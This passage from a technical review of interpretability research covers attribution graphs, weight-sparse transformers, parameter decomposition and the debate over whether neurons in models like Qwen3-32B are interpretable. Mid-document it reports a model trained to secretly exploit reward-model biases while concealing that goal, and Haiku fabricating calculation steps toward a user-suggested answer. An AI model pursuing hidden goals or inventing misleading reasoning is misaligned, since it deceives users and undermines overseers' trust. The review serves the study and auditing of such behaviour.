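*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, reports this kind of failure in a toy model whose true mechanism was known. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, and the resulting explanations still matched the model's behaviour. The Copenhagen example may be a mild case of this failure in a real language model. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, but this interaction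 did not appear in the cross-layer graph.

The main result about Dallas still holds despite this failure, because that graph contained the intermediate step and the swap to California confirmed it in Haiku. But the failure means researchers can't conclude that the model skips an intermediate step just because a graph lacks it. A direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, for example, could be a memorised link or several steps merged into one.

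Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences more broadly in the 18-layer model. They first ablated each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but many individual predictions were wrong. They also made the same change in the model and in the corrected replacement and compared the effects. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but became less similar over further layers, and the replacement was especially bad at predicting how large an effect would be. Larger dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors but did slightly worse on this second test, so using a bigger transcoder does not reliably fix the problem.

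### From single prompts to general rules

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. A complete explanation would need rules that hold for every prompt. The direct connections between transcoder features could serve as such rules, because they depend only on the trained weights. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called these spurious connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and wrote that avoiding them had been the main reason for studying single prompts.

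The problem also affects strong connections. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of the strongest positive connections in the 18-layer model's transcoder joined features that were never active at the same time. Researchers can filter connections by how often both features are active together, but this discards cases in which one feature matters because it always suppresses another.

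The researchers did find general rules for the addition of two numbers between 0 and 99. This task has only 10,000 possible prompts, so they could run them all, as in the research on modular addition, and most of the connections among the features involved made sense. Even so, they had mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text examples. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expected such mistakes to be much more common for features about refusing requests, where nobody can list all the inputs.

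Without general rules, researchers would have to trace very many prompts, which requires automation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone produce attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. *ADAG* automates the step that required the most human judgment. It groups features by what affects them and what they affect, then has a language model describe each group. Its test case was the circuit for state capitals, where the results could be compared with groups and descriptions made by people. The comparison used the best of 20 descriptions from the language model, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes one.

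*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to judge which graphs are interesting, with instructions to look for hidden intermediate concepts, parallel computations and features shared between languages. Lindsey and colleagues had already found all three in Haiku. A language model could sort through far more graphs than people can read, but it will probably be best at finding more examples of known mechanisms. That is a limitation for safety audits, which have to find mechanisms that nobody has described yet.

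### Findings that behaviour had not revealed

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that one set of features estimated the sum as near 92, while another used the final 6 and 9 to compute the last digit, 5, and the two together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. Its answer and explanation therefore don't reveal the method that the researchers found.

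When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warned against reading too much into such matches.

A citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* provided a better test. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active there, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model evidently used the same addition feature to predict the year, although the citation contains no explicit sum.

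The best-known finding concerns rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected it to settle on a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

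The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the others, or the model may not always plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which retests the result on open models, notes that the original paper does not report numerical strengths for its interventions. It also distinguishes two claims: that intervening at the line break can change how the next line ends, and that the model represents the planned word at the line break before writing that line. The distinction matters because a strong enough intervention might change the ending even in a model that never plans.

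Tracing also exposed misleading reasoning. When Haiku had to find the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to produce intermediate steps that looked like a calculation leading to it.

The example closest to a safety audit involved a different model, which Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model had also learned not to admit this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, whatever the topic. It was active in only one when they presented the same questions without the dialogue format. One of the supposed biases was to give poems higher scores if they had an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features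 lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

This is impressive, but the researchers already knew the goal. The transcoder's training text also included invented documents describing the biases, so it had plenty of material for learning the feature. Anthropic's later steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise started from a concept the researchers already suspected was important.

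None of these findings rules out a worse mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that there was a "very significant likelihood" of their method missing computation that matters for safety. They would take a search that found nothing as only modest evidence that a model was safe.

Passing a tracing test only slightly lowers the chance that a model is dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and tracing reveals the problem in a quarter of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and tracing catches 25. The other 75 are among the 975 that pass, so a model that passes still has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the test. In practice, nobody knows what share of problems tracing would catch.

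## Transformers trained to be readable

Developers trained the language models in the last four sections only to predict text, and researchers tried to explain them afterwards. Researchers can also change the training to make the model easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small transformers in which nearly every weight is zero.

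A weight of zero is equivalent to a missing connection. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. If the stream has 2,048 numbers, each neuron has 4,096 connections. In OpenAI's sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, which would leave such a neuron with about four connections. A model with so few connections can't spread one concept over many neurons without using connections needed for other concepts.

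The training program starts with a dense model. After each step, it keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls over the first half of training. The models learned from Python code written by larger OpenAI models. The researchers also gave them a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store that information.

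To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, a program then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it when every other node was fixed at its average over the training text. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single place where a block reads from or writes to the stream. The program aimed for a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

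### Closing a string

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

Two neurons in the first MLP block become active at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

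At the last token, the first neuron determines where an attention head in layer 10 attends, and the head copies the value of the second neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attention score is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at five other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^4/(e^4+5) \approx 0.92$ of the attention. If the second neuron has a value of 1 for a double mark, the head outputs 0.92. With connection weights of 3 to the double closing mark and −3 to the single one, the logits are 2.75 and −2.75, and the double mark gets a probability of 99.6%. For a single opening mark, the second neuron's value is −1, and the single closing mark gets the 99.6% instead.

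This is much closer to a full account than the circuit in GPT-2 small, where the components were whole attention heads and the MLP blocks remained unexplained, but it still covers only one task. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some nodes keep the same meaning on all the training text. The description also treats one input to the attention head, its query, as a constant. Fixing the query at a constant on all the training text raised the loss by about 18% as much as removing the head's contribution altogether.

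A second circuit let the researchers predict an error. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error, making the model close the list with two. The researchers confirmed the long-list error in the whole model, not just in the circuit, and found that similarly capable dense models make it too.

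The researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They only partly disentangled the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### The price of readability

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

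Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that do this are about 16 times faster than the general-purpose ones that can skip scattered zeros. The researchers think that even purpose-built chips couldn't close the gap, and that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

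With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, GPT-2 small, already a modest model in 2019, has about 124 million weights.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

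The search for the smallest circuit can also go wrong. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but their advantage on the third was weaker and less consistent.

Drori then gave the pruning program the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model would have learned this from stories, yet the program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of over 95%. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Choosing what to delete is a kind of training, and it can produce behaviour that the original model never had.

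Another task used sentences with a man's and a woman's name, in which the next pronoun refers to the first person. A circuit can choose the correct pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree only when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that followed the second rule and was almost always wrong on these sentences.

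Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller and possibly less faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They also don't affect the prediction about long lists, because that error occurred in the unpruned model. However, they mean that a small, readable circuit with good accuracy is weak evidence of faithfulness by itself.

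### How many of the weights make sense

Researchers can also study what each weight does without choosing tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights from MLP blocks and had a language model describe the places in the text where the predictions changed. They then tested each description on new text. A description passed if it covered no more than half of all positions, restoring the weight only where the description applied undid at least 75% of the damage from deleting it, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%.

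On the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model had a reliable description, compared with 9.6% for a sparse model trained on stories, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for a small dense Pythia model. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the sampled weights in OpenAI's model still had no short description that worked. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

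The share of that model's weights that counts as explained depends heavily on whether zeros are included. About 99% of the weights are zero, and a zero needs no explanation, so someone who counted the zeros could say that more than 99% of the weights are explained.

### A testbed of children's stories

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes an alternative to sparse weights: a five-layer model with dense weights but very few active neurons. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight strongest stay active on any token. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

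A language model described 100 random neurons and then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron was active on new examples. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat". On 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough, with a median of 12.

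These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain attention, and each covers a single prompt. The researchers also found them by searching for small sets of neurons with everything else set to zero, the kind of search that gave Drori's program misleading results.

The model is more useful for testing other methods, because its MLP outputs are sums of a few known directions. The central assumption behind SAEs therefore holds in this model, but the closest SAE entry to each true direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47, compared with 0.71 for a transcoder. This shows that SAEs can miss much of the structure even when that assumption is correct.

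Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and found a milder trade-off than OpenAI had. Making the MLP blocks 2.3 times wider roughly made up for the accuracy lost by cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8. But all 35 models were tiny, and the researchers don't expect models this small to contain features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

### Bridges to an existing model

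Most people who want to inspect an AI system have an ordinary dense model. To connect dense models to sparse ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, the first few blocks of one model process the text, a bridge translates their output, and the other model runs its remaining blocks on the result. This combination is trained to predict the same next token as the dense model.

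A researcher can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. The team tried this on a four-layer dense model. When they switched the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon also rose, though less steeply.

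The team calls these results preliminary, and they cover two hand-picked signals in a very small model. They show that the dense model holds the relevant information where the bridge can read it, but not that the dense model computes this information the way the sparse model does. Training tested only combinations with a single switch between the models, and a sparse block can learn to give the right output by its own method, as a transcoder can.

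### Splitting up a trained model's weights

Parameter decomposition needs no second language model. It splits each weight matrix of an existing model into simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Part $c$ measures how far its input $x$ points along the direction $v_c$, and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. But the same matrix can be split exactly in many ways. For example, a matrix that returns two numbers, $a$ and $b$, unchanged can be split into a part that copies $a$ and a part that copies $b$. It can also be split into a part that writes their average in both places and a part that adds half their difference, $(a-b)/2$, to the first place and subtracts it from the second.

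*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) favors splits into simple parts, with as few parts as possible needed on any given input. Christensen and Smith (2025) used this method in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* to recover the two steps of an induction circuit in a toy model. They also found parts of GPT-2 small related to golf and basketball.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test for whether a part is necessary much stricter. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary ablation might suggest that neither matters, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. Under the stricter test, a part counts as unnecessary only if it can be weakened or removed in any combination with the other unnecessary parts without significantly changing the model's output. There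 are too many combinations to try them all, so the training method samples some at random and searches for the most damaging ones.

The team, half of whom work at the startup Goodfire, applied this to every attention and MLP matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They left out the embedding, which holds more than half of the weights. About 10,000 parts remained in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. The last column below is the share of the model's training after which it had predicted text equally well:

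| Parts running | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unnecessary parts removed | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 scored 10% on a similar measure for one layer, so a comparable score for a whole model is good, although the two models are too different for a close comparison. But after 160 rounds of a more damaging search for the worst combination of supposedly unnecessary parts, the output no longer resembled the original model's at all. The researchers argue that no decomposition should have to survive every such attack.

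Two results address weaknesses of the methods in earlier sections. When the team allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders of different sizes used nearly all their entries. The method also finds parts inside attention. One pair made several heads in a layer attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention.

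The researchers also traced how the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". With ordinary ablation, they found a 14-part circuit that gave the right answer but failed completely under the stricter test. Under that test, the circuit for even the shorter prompt "< u" had 162 parts. OpenAI's circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes. The units and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that even punctuation may be much more complicated in a dense model, and that many small circuits in the literature are missing pieces.

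To test whether they could use their understanding of the model, the researchers rewrote one part so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better. *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition* reports that retraining a single number destroyed the same model's ability to predict German.

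Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete. Their graphs show which parts influence which, but not how the parts combine inside the neurons, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. The team nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in its announcement, which was narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

One test gives reason to doubt that Goodfire's method works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried it on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model several texts on which a part was active, plus one intruder, and the model picked out the intruder no more often than chance. With their own method, it did so 62% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also applied their method to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

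In the main tests, however, they decomposed only one matrix per model, and Qwen3-8B has about 250. Their method also uses an SAE-like dictionary to decide when a part is active, so it may have the same problems as SAEs. And they dropped the requirement that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Dropping it is partly why the method scales, but it also removed the check that made Goodfire's explanations more trustworthy.

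### From some transformers to all

If OpenAI's team had explained every weight of a sparse model, they would have proved that a transformer can be completely explained, and so that the architecture itself doesn't make this impossible. They would not have shown that anyone can explain Llama or Qwen. Sparse training selects for models that are easy to explain, so success with them is poor evidence about models trained without that selection.

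Showing that the sparse model behaves like the dense one would not help either, because networks can solve the same task perfectly by different methods, as the networks for modular addition did.

Gao and colleagues reasonably reply that transformers of all kinds may learn the same recurring mechanisms, which are easier to see in sparse ones. Researchers could then use a series of readable models, perhaps up to the ability of GPT-3, to learn what to look for in dense models. Some evidence supports this. Researchers first described induction heads in toy models and later found them in GPT-2 small. Dense models also made the error on long lists that was predicted from a sparse circuit, though other mechanisms could cause it too. Sparse and dense models have difficulty predicting mostly the same tokens, but this similarity in behaviour may not reflect shared mechanisms.

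Even if the reply is right, a mechanism found in a readable model is only a hypothesis about a dense one, and researchers have to test it by ablation in the dense model. Mechanisms may differ even between related models. Some of GPT-2 medium's heads for the indirect object task did not behave like those in GPT-2 small. Researchers also can't use this approach to find mechanisms that appear only in models too capable for anyone to train in sparse form. Training even a GPT-3-level series would take 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute.

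The team suggests saving compute by training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important topic, such as deception or refusal. This could strengthen a safety argument about a dense model, but only for the kinds of text the researchers thought to include. Gao defends the ambitious programme, but he and his colleagues also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

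## The 2026 audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B

If people could read an ordinary model's neurons directly, they wouldn't need sparse training or learned dictionaries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that people mostly can. He works at Goodfire, the startup involved in the research on parameter decomposition. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary.

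The essay attracted attention partly because Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. He worked at OpenAI on the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous, and he later started the company's project to label neurons automatically.

### How OpenAI scored labels in 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues described that project in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on passages that strongly activated the neuron, with the activations marked. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 5,200 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7, the level at which the predictions account for about half of the variance.

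A correct description can fail this test. Suppose a neuron responds only to the Titanic. Across ten tokens, its activation is 10 on the ship's name, 1 on four other tokens about the ship, and 0 on five unrelated tokens. Someone given only this description might predict 1 for the five tokens about the ship and 0 for the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is then 0.48, so the neuron fails even though the description is correct. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons whose labels predict their activations well, and many of the others could also respond to only one thing.

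The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had been no easier to interpret that year. A human rater scored them on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

### From cats and cars to a V shape

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, from the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen the pictures hundreds of times before he asked what they had in common and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face does not. The V-shape label is better than "cats and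 cars" because it also covers these cases, whereas resemblance to a cat would not explain why the neuron responds to a pool table but not to a dobermann.

Cammarata also reinterpreted the circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and presented as the first example of superposition. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network does this, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

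His retrained versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. In the original, he and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer. After he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by up to 300 times. The neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a large one has neurons for many specific kinds. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, the smaller versions should have packed more unrelated things together, as the toy networks did when they stored five features in two dimensions.

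This is evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, although Cammarata also judged what was easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, because superposition appeared in the toy networks only when features were rare, and text contains far more rare things than a collection of labelled photographs does.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata offers a different explanation of why one neuron in a language model responds to several things. In a process he calls recursive generalization, a neuron branches out during training from its first pattern into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, even though the patterns developed from one another during training.

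In a frontier model, he found a neuron active mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr", and the Bengali also fitted the pattern once he translated it. Before these checks, he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture.

Which of the two theories is right affects how we can explain a model. If a network groups unrelated things in a neuron merely because they rarely occur together, we learn nothing from the grouping and have to separate them before we can study anything else. If it groups related things, we can study the neurons directly and may also learn something from the grouping.

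Other research partly supports Cammarata. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that polysemantic structures are not random and carry over between models with different architectures and training. But they still attribute these structures to superposition and describe the associations as not fully intelligible. Their result doesn't decide between the theories, because superposition could also produce structures that carry over. Which features can share a neuron without interfering with each other depends on which ones occur together in text, and this is much the same for every model trained on similar text.

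Recursive generalization is also hard to refute with a single neuron, because a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated, but all come from Italy. The example is meant to show that a seemingly random set can make sense, but it also shows how easily a reader can find a connection after the fact. Testing the neuron on new examples, such as Italian and French espresso machines, would help show whether it responds to Italian products.

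### What the audit counted

In Qwen3-32B, as in most recent language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g$ (the gate) and $u$, and multiplies them after applying a nonlinear function to the first:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\, u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

With $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the activation is 5.7. With $u = -2$, it is −5.7, and the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. The two signs can therefore serve different functions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls each sign of a neuron's activation a pole.

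Qwen3-32B's published configuration lists 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. The 2–4% of poles that nobody yet understands would number between 66,000 and 131,000. They would belong to between 33,000 and 131,000 neurons, since both poles of a neuron can be unexplained. Another 229,000 or so poles would have two functions. In OpenAI's sparse model, the centre of the circuit for closing a string uses only two neurons and two attention channels, so tens of thousands of unexplained neurons could easily contain a mechanism that an auditor would want to know about.

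The essay gives no sample size or margin of error with its percentages. At least some of the judging was automatic, since Cammarata describes mistakes made by a tool that sorted activations into jobs. The tool looked only at the preceding text, so it assigned several unrelated jobs to a neuron for the Titanic. In many of these cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". He writes that supposedly unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be related when his team examines them closely.

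That may be true, but rechecking only the neurons that appeared to fail can raise the share of clean neurons and cannot lower it. The audit would also need to recheck neurons that passed, because a tool can miss a neuron's extra function as easily as it can report one that doesn't exist.

Deciding what counted as one job was partly a matter of choice. Cammarata's example is closely related idioms in two languages, which one person would count as one thing and another as two. The result also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. The Titanic neuron activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. Cammarata counts these as offshoots of the main job. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, he estimated that about 97% of the neurons were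 not arbitrary mixtures. He would rather not have given a single score, but early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The best evidence about the jump from 1.7% to 90% is Cammarata's second look at GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools, he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
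|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| What counted | Label predicts activations | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The difference between 1.7% and 70% is too large to be chance, since a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. It also can't come from a change in the model, because GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2019. The increase must come from better tools and a different standard, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would separate the two effects.

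The remaining 20 points reflect both a newer model and a different unit of counting. A neuron with one job for positive activations and another for negative ones counts as two clean poles, whereas a count of whole neurons would classify it as having two jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. This matters less for GPT-2, whose neurons' activations can barely go below zero. Neurons in newer models may well be cleaner, but these figures don't establish by how much.

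thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the debate, likewise warned that the two percentages don't measure the same thing. He judged the work solid and important but thought that some of the reactions had got out of hand. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI had written that the day might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history".

Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay. One observer quoted in the review noticed that the people celebrating it on his timeline were mostly OpenAI staff from outside the field, while researchers within it, including Leo Gao, were calling it "fine". Neel Nanda found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay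 little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they are shares of different things. Someone can know the main topic of nearly every neuron and still know very little about what the network computes with them. In the two-neuron network for absolute values, for example, correct labels for both neurons did not reveal what the network returned for −3.

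### Testing the labels

Nanda also objected that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Some of the labels are very broad or unusual. For example, one neuron supposedly tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version.

Cammarata partly anticipates this complaint in his essay. He writes that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who may not have found the right explanation yet, and that what matters is why several things share a neuron. This is a fair answer to people who want every neuron to match an English noun. But it makes the theory harder to falsify, because an unexplained neuron can always be blamed on poor tools. Testing predictions is a better way to settle the matter than arguing about how many concepts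 a label contains.

Goodfire published such tests on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper that Cammarata had promised, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on its neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers then tested in three ways:

- *Detection:* given a description, another model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
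- *Simulation:* the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that any such substitute could have undone.
- *Synthesis:* using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The synthesis result is impressive because a vague or mistaken description would rarely lead to such extreme activations. The detection result is weaker than it seems, because even a description that is far too broad, such as "ships", would usually be enough to tell a passage about the Titanic from random text. Passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder test. None of the three tests is good at revealing that a neuron occasionally responds to something else, since a description that omits this can still be right on most of the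 text where the neuron is strongly active. The paper's appendix gives the example of a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

The companion paper is also more cautious than the essay. It counts "modes" rather than jobs. A mode is a group of situations in which a neuron plays the same part in the network's circuits. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but Tigges and colleagues say that some are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing. Their work supports the idea that neurons are worth studying but doesn't confirm the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that figure but had not published any results by 28 November.

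### Weak activations

A neuron's label can safely ignore weak activations if they don't matter. Tigges and colleagues tested whether they do by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer in total, of which the researchers kept the strongest 320. They also left intact another expert, which processes every token. As inneratom-ai pointed out, counting that expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

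inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each one needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rose, because the models grew much faster than the share fell:

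| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This post has had no formal review, but its method is simple and others can repeat it on public models. Its results show that a "sparse" explanation can still be very large. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line label, explaining how the model chose a single token would take 286,000 of those labels. Many of these neurons would presumably matter very little individually, but an explanation that left them all out would not reproduce the model's predictions as well.

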